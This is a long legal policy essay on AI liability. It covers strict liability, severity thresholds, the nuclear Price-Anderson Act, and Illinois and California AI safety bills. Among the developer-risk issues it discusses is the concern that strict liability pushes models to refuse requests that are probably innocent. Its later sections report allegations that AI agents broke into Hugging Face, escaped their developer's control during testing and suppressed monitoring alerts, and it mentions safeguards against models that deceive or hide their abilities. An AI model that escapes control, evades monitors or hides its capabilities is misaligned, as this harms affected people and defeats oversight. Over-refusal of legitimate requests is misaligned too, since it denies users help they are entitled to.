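Requiring a minimum amount of harm for liability would defeat this plan. The actual harm in the example is only $10 million, so a $500 million minimum would keep the case out of court, and the developer would never pay for having risked a catastrophe. An accident that falls below the minimum may also be the best evidence a court will ever get about the risk of a far more harmful one.

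The plan has its own serious difficulties. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to let them greatly exceed the compensation. Weil acknowledges both obstacles but argues that state courts or legislatures could change the rules. The probability in the calculation is also very hard to estimate. If the jury had put it at 0.02 percent, the punitive damages would have been $200 million. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates before a failure has revealed anything about the system.

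The award would also have to be larger if many dangerous deployments never led to a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten did, a developer would pay an average of $200 million for each $2 billion risk it took. Some catastrophes may also come without a smaller accident first. In the online discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agreed that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He wants the size of the award to depend heavily on how closely those accidents and the catastrophic risk are linked.

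His other proposals deal with insolvency more directly. Developers would need liability insurance that increased with the dangerous capabilities of their models, so an insurer would examine the risk before release. If the $5 billion developer had another $20 billion of cover, victims of the $50 billion disaster could recover half their losses instead of a tenth. The developer would also pay for the risk through its premiums before anyone was hurt. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), a summary of his February 2026 talk, lists this insurance alongside strict liability and punitive damages.

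### Strict liability and its critics

Weil prefers strict liability to negligence partly because courts would not have to decide what reasonable care means for a technology that few judges understand. He also argues that strict liability would encourage safety research. Under negligence, a developer is liable only if it falls short of established safety practices, so a developer that follows them has little legal reason to look for better ones. Under strict liability, it would still have to pay for accidents that those practices failed to prevent.

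Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence because it lets courts consider a model's benefits to people other than its developer. Suppose a user asks a model for code that could help defend or attack a network. Under strict liability, the developer pays if the user attacks someone but receives only a small part of the benefit if the user defends the network. The developer will therefore tend to make the model refuse, even when the request is probably innocent. A court applying negligence law could find that providing the code was reasonable.

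Weil answers that governments can subsidize useful AI development separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about this request, because the developer would receive the money whether or not the model refused. Only a subsidy for providing particular kinds of help in particular circumstances would work, and he doubts that legislators could design one. His reply is convincing for requests like this one, but less so for models that could help someone make a biological weapon, because society loses less when those models refuse.

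A compromise would be to reserve strict liability for abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan thinks the boundary would be hard to draw. He compares three models: one that can carry out a long attack on critical infrastructure by itself, one that can find weaknesses in sophisticated code, and one that can find them only in simple code. The models differ in how likely they are to cause serious harm, and he argues that negligence law can account for such differences more openly than a fixed category can.

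A legislature could set a numerical threshold, for example by applying strict liability to any model that could contribute to more than fifty casualties. A court would still have to decide how likely those casualties had been and how much the model had contributed. The rule might also cover a model with a tiny chance of helping in a large attack but not one that often helped with smaller attacks.

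Ramakrishnan also criticizes liability in general, arguing that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating new dangers and disclosing what they find. If a company tests its model and finds that it can help poison a water supply, a victim's lawyer can use the result as evidence that such an attack was foreseeable. Skipping the test avoids creating that evidence, although a court might consider the company's ignorance careless. Ramakrishnan concludes that officials or neutral experts must be able to check whether developers are looking for risks. This argument supports regulation more than it supports a liability floor, because a floor would remove the reason to hide small dangers but not the largest ones.

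### Four uses of a number

Liability law can use a severity threshold in at least four ways, and a lower figure doesn't always hurt developers.

| Use of the number | What a lower figure changes | Effect on developers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor for claims | People can sue over smaller harms | Hurts them | The $500 million minimum that some commentators wrongly saw in SB 1047 |
| Content of a duty of care | Developers must guard against smaller disasters | Hurts them | SB 1047's actual use of the $500 million figure |
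| Trigger for special rules | The special rules apply to smaller accidents | Hurts them if the rules favour victims | The Price-Anderson Act, on nuclear accidents |
| Boundary of an immunity | Developers escape liability for smaller disasters as well | Helps them | SB 3444, a 2026 bill in Illinois |

Ordinary negligence law already requires developers to guard against foreseeable injuries of any size, so lowering the severity threshold in a statutory duty of care may barely change a careful developer's precautions. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that courts applying the negligence duty look for reasonable practice, and that voluntary AI safety standards already help to define it. A lower threshold does, however, let the state enforce a duty that previously could be enforced only if a victim sued.

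The other three uses don't need this qualification. A floor, a trigger or an immunity can change the result of a lawsuit even if the developer's conduct and the victims' injuries stay the same.

### Five casualties at a nuclear plant

The Price-Anderson Act, the American law on compensation for nuclear accidents, sets a very low severity threshold for special rules. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the plant's operator can lose several of its usual defences. The U.S. Congress introduced this arrangement in *Public Law 89-645* (1966).

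The current regulation, eCFR's *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*, sets two conditions, and an accident has to meet both. One concerns radiation or contamination outside the plant. It is met, for example, if someone outside might have received a whole-body dose above 20 rem, a unit of radiation dose. The other concerns harm outside the plant, and any one of these is enough:

- Five or more people die or go to hospital within 30 days, with objective clinical evidence of physical injury from the nuclear material.
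- One person suffers at least $2.5 million of damage, or everyone together suffers at least $5 million.
- At least fifty people each suffer $5,000 or more of damage, and the total is at least $1 million.

Once the commission makes the declaration, the operator can no longer argue that it was not at fault or that the victim was partly to blame. It also can't rely on a time limit if the victim sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* authorizes these waivers, which are written into the operator's insurance and indemnity agreements. Victims still have to prove that the accident caused their injury and show how much they lost.

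Someone injured in an accident below the threshold can still bring an ordinary tort claim, but the operator keeps its defences. Lowering the threshold from five casualties to two would therefore hurt operators, who would lose those defences in more accidents.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows how much the radiation condition matters. The commission decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Yet by 2000, insurers and others had paid more than $70 million in damages and expenses, mostly because of the evacuation, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000). That is more than fourteen times the $5 million threshold, so the accident probably failed the radiation condition instead. Lowering the threshold to $500,000 would have made no difference. People were also able to receive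 compensation without the special rules.

Residents asked the commission to relax its criteria, and in 1985 it proposed options that included cutting the whole-body dose threshold from 20 rem to 5, partly to match the levels at which officials consider emergency measures such as evacuation. A nuclear utility official had warned earlier that a lower threshold would raise insurance premiums and might eventually make cover hard to get. The commission dropped the proposal in 2000, reasoning that the emergency levels "have no bearing" on when an operator should lose its defences, because those levels exist to protect people while there is still time to act.

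The nuclear figures are better evidence for this claim than the chemical thresholds, because both measure a radiation dose and the commission explained why they should differ. It accepted a lower dose for a protective measure than for a rule that made operators easier to sue. But the commission was not free to choose any threshold, because the statute required both a substantial release and substantial damage.

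However, five people in hospital can help trigger a demanding liability rule, while SB 53 requires a plan only for incidents with more than fifty casualties. The dollar figures date from 1968 and have never risen with inflation. Prices have increased roughly ninefold since then, so these thresholds are now much easier to reach.

Nuclear operators can accept such a low trigger because the Act protects them in other ways. They must buy as much private insurance as they can get on reasonable terms and join an industry pool. After a large accident at one plant, the pool can charge each participating operator up to $95.8 million per reactor, adjusted for inflation. The Act caps total liability for the accident at roughly the amount the private insurance and the pool provide together. Congress has promised to consider further compensation for harm beyond the cap. The pool lets victims recover more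 than the responsible company could pay alone, but the cap, like insolvency, spares companies the full cost of the worst disasters they might cause.

Weil rejects Price-Anderson as a model for AI for this reason. Nobody knows how to guarantee the safety of very capable AI systems, so he wants their developers to bear the risk of catastrophe themselves or through private insurance. He takes no position on whether the arrangement suits nuclear energy, where regulators know how to make plants safe. Because his objection is to the cap, a legislature could still copy the low trigger for special rules, or the shared insurance, without limiting what developers owe.

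The trigger for a special rule can also be how the model behaved, rather than a number. Ramakrishnan proposes that if a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the victim's family should be able to take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. The rule would apply even if only one person died.

### An immunity in Illinois

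Illinois considered using a severity threshold to protect developers. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026. To count as a critical harm under the bill, an event had to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of damage to property. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

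A developer would have been exempt from liability for a critical harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a report on the model at release. Ordinary carelessness alone would not have made such a developer liable. A developer could also have qualified for the exemption by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models, provided it had produced a similar protocol.

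Under this bill, a lower threshold would have protected developers more. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model without good safeguards, and the model helps someone seriously injure seventy people with a nerve agent. If the threshold were 100, the victims could sue the developer for negligence, but if it were fifty, the developer could claim the immunity and the victims might recover nothing from it. The lower threshold would also have required the developer to address smaller disasters in its protocol, but adding a few pages would have been a small burden compared with facing seventy lawsuits.

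The immunity would have reversed the usual arguments in court. With a liability floor, victims want to show that the damage was large enough to let them sue. Under SB 3444, a developer facing claims for $950 million would have wanted to show that the real damage was over $1 billion, while the victims argued that it was less. The definition also didn't require a single incident, so a developer could have argued that several smaller attacks added up to 100 casualties and that the later attacks therefore removed a claim the first victims already had.

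A partial defence of the bill is that liability does little to deter disasters a developer could never pay for, so giving up some liability in return for published safety plans might be reasonable. But the immunity also covered much smaller disasters. The $5 billion developer could pay for a $2 billion disaster in full, yet under the bill it would have owed nothing for negligence.

SB 3444 also set no minimum standard for the tests, risk thresholds and safeguards that a developer had to summarize in its protocol. Read literally, the bill required the developer to follow the protocol only until release. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that legislatures may choose to protect companies that comply with regulations, but they urge caution because courts normally treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability. Under SB 3444, a developer could have avoided liability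 by complying with rules it had largely written itself.

OpenAI supported Illinois bill SB3444 (Tolomia, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, 2026). The Senate extended the bill's deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May without a floor vote (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

Illinois enacted a different AI safety law that summer. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July and that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. Large developers will have to publish safety information and undergo yearly outside audits from 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's summary written before the signing, notes that the state will enforce the law and that individuals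 get no right to sue under it. This protects developers much less than SB 3444 would have, because an injured person should still be able to bring an ordinary negligence claim, as under SB 53, which SB 3444's immunity would have blocked.

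## Can a disclosure threshold be kept out of liability?

A person injured by an AI model can sue its developer for negligence with or without SB 53. But SB 53 makes large developers write down which disasters their models might contribute to, how they plan to respond and what their tests found, and a victim's lawyer can use such documents as evidence. The fifty-person figure helps determine what goes into them, so it could affect who wins a lawsuit even though it doesn't set a minimum harm for bringing one.

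In section 5(c) of SB 53, the California Legislature provided that the act's duties add to those under other law and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". In section 1(p), one of the act's findings, the Legislature declares an intent to create more transparency but adds that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Because the finding refers to foreseeable risks rather than the defined term "catastrophic risk", the fifty-person figure does not apply to it.

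### What the developer knew

A company's own documents can help a victim prove that the harm was foreseeable, as negligence law requires. Suppose a developer's risk assessment records a serious chance that its model will help a novice make a nerve agent and injure two hundred people. An attacker then uses the model to injure twelve. All twelve can cite the assessment, because courts generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm that occurred, not the number of victims.

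The threshold can even create evidence about harms that fall below it. If a developer leaves an attack out of its framework because it would injure only forty people, someone has probably written that estimate down. A memo showing that the company foresaw those injuries and decided it had no duty to plan for them would be very useful to the victims if they sued.

SB 53 does not block this use of a company's documents, and section 5(c) suggests that legislators wanted ordinary lawsuits to continue as before. The public-records exemption for incident reports and summaries of internal risks does not cover lawsuits, so a court could order the company to produce its own copies. A company that redacts a published document must keep what it removed for five years, so the information should still exist when a plaintiff asks for it.

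Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bars a plaintiff from using improvements made after an accident to prove negligence. A developer can therefore strengthen its framework after an attack without conceding that the old version was careless, but the section does not stop a plaintiff from using the old version itself as evidence of negligence.

A lower severity threshold would therefore give plaintiffs more documents to use. Ramakrishnan's worry that lawsuits discourage companies from looking for dangers applies here too, because a developer can choose which tests to promise.

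### What other developers do

A plaintiff can also use other companies' safety plans to show what reasonable care requires. Courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug companies did not supply radios either, but the court thought the whole industry might have been too slow to adopt them. Courts can also treat a company's own safety rules as evidence of what due care requires, as California's Supreme Court did with an employer's rules in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968).

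SB 53 makes such comparisons easier by requiring every large developer to publish a framework on the same ten matters and explain how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If four developers promise outside tests for biological weapons before each release and a fifth does not, the fifth will have to explain why.

Here the fifty-person figure could help the defendant. A developer sued over an attack that injured twelve people might tell the jury that the whole industry plans for attacks with more than fifty casualties, because that is what the law requires. Under section 5(c), SB 53 relieves nobody of duties under other law, so this argument is not a complete defence, but a jury might still find it persuasive. If the figure were a thousand, the argument would be available in many more cases. Anyone worried about the figure's influence on lawsuits therefore has a reason to want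 it low.

### When a breach counts as carelessness

Section 669 of California's Evidence Code is the most direct route from a safety statute to a negligence claim. A court presumes that a defendant failed to take due care if four conditions hold:

1. The defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation.
2. The violation caused death or injury to a person or property.
3. The harm resulted from the kind of event that the law was designed to prevent.
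4. The victim belonged to the group that the law was designed to protect.

The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a sensible person who wanted to obey the law would have done in the circumstances. The section helps a plaintiff who already has a negligence claim prove one part of it, but does not create a separate right to sue.

Most breaches of SB 53 would fail the second condition. A developer that forgets to publish the languages its model supports has broken the law, but the omission won't injure anyone. A large developer also violates the act if it fails to comply with its own framework, and that kind of violation could cause injuries. Suppose a large developer promises in its framework to block requests for help with nerve agents but turns the filter off, and the model helps an attacker injure thirty people. If the filter would have stopped the attack, the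 violation caused the injuries.

The developer would then argue under the third condition that SB 53 was designed to prevent disasters with more than fifty casualties, not thirty. The fifty-casualty figure could matter most here in a negligence case. The victims could answer that the relevant event is a chemical attack with expert help from a model, and that the number of people on the train was a matter of luck. They probably have the better argument, because the condition concerns the nature of the event, and a rule meant to prevent an attack that could injure hundreds still covers that attack when it injures thirty.

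The developer could also argue, regardless of the number, that SB 53 was designed to prevent public ignorance rather than chemical attacks. A court might agree, because section 1(p) says the legislature intended "to create more transparency". The victims could reply that the same sentence also refers to due care, and that a framework is defined as a set of protocols to manage and mitigate catastrophic risks. The outcome is uncertain, but section 5(c) makes it hard to argue that SB 53 excludes the presumption altogether, because section 669 is part of existing law.

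If courts did apply section 669, a specific promise would expose a developer to a greater risk of liability than a vague one. A developer that had never promised a filter could still lose an ordinary negligence case, but its victims could not establish the presumption by showing that it broke such a promise.

### Misleading statements

SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk depends partly on the fifty-person figure, but its separate ban on misleading statements by a large developer about following its own framework does not. If a developer says it ran every test it promised but skipped one, the statement is misleading whatever the law's figure is.

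Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, but a statement that violates SB 53 may also break other laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and a practice can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. A private plaintiff suing under that law must have lost money or property, and can get restitution or an injunction but not damages. Investors can sue under federal securities law if a company knowingly or recklessly misled them and they lost money as a result. SB 53's exclusion of share-price losses applies only to SB 53, so it does not protect a company from investor suits.

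This route is less useful to people hurt in an attack, who usually have not read the developer's safety plan and so could not easily show that they relied on it.

Plaintiffs might also rely on the word "unlawful" in California's Unfair Competition Law. California courts have often let plaintiffs use that law to enforce statutes that gave them no right to sue, unless the legislature clearly ruled this out. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalty, but the statute doesn't mention restitution or injunctions, so a customer who paid for a model because of a false safety promise might try this route, and Section 5(c) would help.

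### The Midas Project's allegations

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the act took effect. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. The framework required special protection against models that deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. According to the Midas Project, this requirement applied to any model with a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had said in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it was treating the model as high risk, though it lacked definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

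OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Using tests and the judgment of internal experts, it had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release.

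Both sides' arguments would have been the same if the fifty-person figure had been twenty-five or five hundred, because they were arguing about the conditions OpenAI had set for itself. The figure could have mattered only if OpenAI had claimed that the missing safeguards had nothing to do with catastrophic risk and so were not part of its statutory framework, and Nolan reports no such claim.

The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including assessments of the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Like the first, this complaint depended on what the company had promised. There is no public sign that either allegation has led to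 a penalty.

Critics had used the framework in the same way after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Fortune that the models seemed to have reached the framework's "critical" level for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI had to put safeguards in place before continuing development. A plaintiff's lawyer could make the same argument to a jury.

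### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first by a state over these cyberattacks. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance on its first page, and neither requires any casualties, let alone fifty.

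A public nuisance affects a community or a considerable number of people, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). That is a vague kind of severity threshold, and many people can suffer a nuisance without anyone being hurt. California argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. It wants injunctions, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. At that rate, the penalties for four hundred violations by one defendant would equal SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

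The complaint uses several of the routes described above. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", partly because OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for almost a decade. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public by saying it tested models in secure, closely monitored environments. It quotes OpenAI's statement to the attorney general's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than eighty times during testing, though these were not eighty confirmed cyberattacks.

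OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Bonta's claims are still allegations, and no court had ruled on them when he filed the case.

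A state official said in August that the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, but three months later it was the main subject of a state lawsuit. Falling below that threshold gave OpenAI no protection under other law, which is consistent with section 5(c).

The suit may also discourage companies from disclosing problems. In September, OpenAI had promised to disclose rogue behaviour by its models "even when significance is uncertain", Reuters reported. Bonta's complaint then cited OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and a later research report that found more capable models harder to supervise. A lawyer at another AI company might well advise it to publish less. But the complaint also accuses OpenAI of withholding information from investigators, so staying silent is risky too.

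### The same definition in heavier laws

A legislature can also connect a disclosure figure to heavier consequences by copying it into another law. Illinois has already copied the fifty-person figure into SB 315, its audit law of July 2026. The law uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California and New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Starting in 2028, outside auditors will check each year whether large developers have substantially complied with the act.

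Lowering the threshold makes the audit somewhat more expensive, because the framework covers more scenarios and the auditor has more to check. The audit also produces stronger evidence than a company's own plan. The auditor must describe every material deviation from the act, with an explanation and recommendations. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and keep the full version for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward. If an attacker exploits a weakness that an auditor pointed out a year earlier, the developer will struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

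The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) confirms that SB 315 gives victims no right to sue, but breaches of the act could still matter in negligence cases. Illinois courts generally treat violating a safety statute as initial evidence of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it acted reasonably. A developer could point out that the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has no opening findings, whereas another Illinois bill copied California's sentence on due care. But the omission is weak evidence of legislators' intent, since findings create no duties.

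Senator Jerry McNerney's original 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. It specified which kinds of danger certifiers had to address, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, without setting a number of casualties. Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026, but this defence comes from the original proposal and should not be read into the signed act. The proposal shows that a legislature can connect safety work to liability without a severity threshold, although the protection would then cover small harms as well as large ones.

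Illinois's failed SB 3444 would have attached an immunity to a figure of one hundred people. If legislators did the same with California's fifty-person figure, they would be using it for a purpose that nobody considered when the state chose it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would have a similar effect.

### Should the figure be higher, or should there be two?

Legislators could set even a disclosure threshold as though it might one day be used to establish liability, which usually means setting it higher. This caution has some appeal because they cannot control what courts and later legislatures will do with the threshold.

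But a higher casualty threshold would do little to keep safety plans out of court. An assessment of an attack on five hundred people would still be good evidence in a lawsuit by twelve people, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would have been the same at any threshold. If California raised the threshold to five hundred, a developer could immediately leave an attack with two hundred casualties out of its framework, and an engineer who warned about such an attack would lose one of her grounds for protection.

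The break-even formula also doesn't clearly support a higher threshold, because the fear of lawsuits can make planning more effective as well as more expensive. The hypothetical planning duty that cost $50,000 a year per risk broke even at $500 million, or about thirty-eight lives. If the fear of lawsuits adds $20,000 in legal fees for each risk, the break-even severity rises to $700 million, or about fifty-four lives. But if that fear also makes the company take its plan more seriously, so that planning prevents 2 percent of the harm instead of 1 percent, the break-even severity falls to $350 million, or about twenty-seven lives, even with the added fees. The formula should leave out compensation, because it shifts an existing loss from the victim to the developer.

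Separate figures are a better answer to the problem of borrowed definitions. A legislature could keep fifty for safety plans and write a higher number, under a different name, into any power to stop a release. Chemical safety law already works this way. However, separate figures would add complexity. Latham & Watkins expects companies that comply with the California and New York laws to need only modest adjustments for most of the Illinois act, largely because the three laws share their definitions. If several states each had two figures, companies would have more to track and commentators would be more likely to confuse the numbers. Separate figures also would not limit a plan's use as evidence.

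Only an express bar could keep a disclosure threshold out of liability, and there are precedents. Federal law does not allow anyone to use a railroad's accident report to the government in a lawsuit for damages over the same accident. Adding a similar clause to SB 53 would let developers report incidents more frankly. California's consumer privacy act provides that it cannot serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law. A clause like that in SB 53 would stop customers from using the Unfair Competition Law to enforce SB 53.

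A broad bar on using disclosures as evidence would hurt victims. A passenger hurt in a train crash can call witnesses and examine the track, but someone injured with the help of an AI model may have no evidence of what the developer knew except the developer's own documents. If the bar covered those documents, a company could record a danger in its safety plan, do nothing about it, and keep the record from the jury. The bar would also weaken one of the few reasons a company has to take its plan seriously.

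A narrower bar would keep much less evidence from plaintiffs, because it could protect the incident report itself while leaving the underlying facts, test results and safety plans available. Legislators could also provide that the severity threshold is not evidence that a developer did or did not take reasonable care, so that a developer could not defend itself by saying the law required plans only for more than fifty casualties. Section 5(c) already implies much of this, but an explicit sentence would be easier for a judge to read to a jury.
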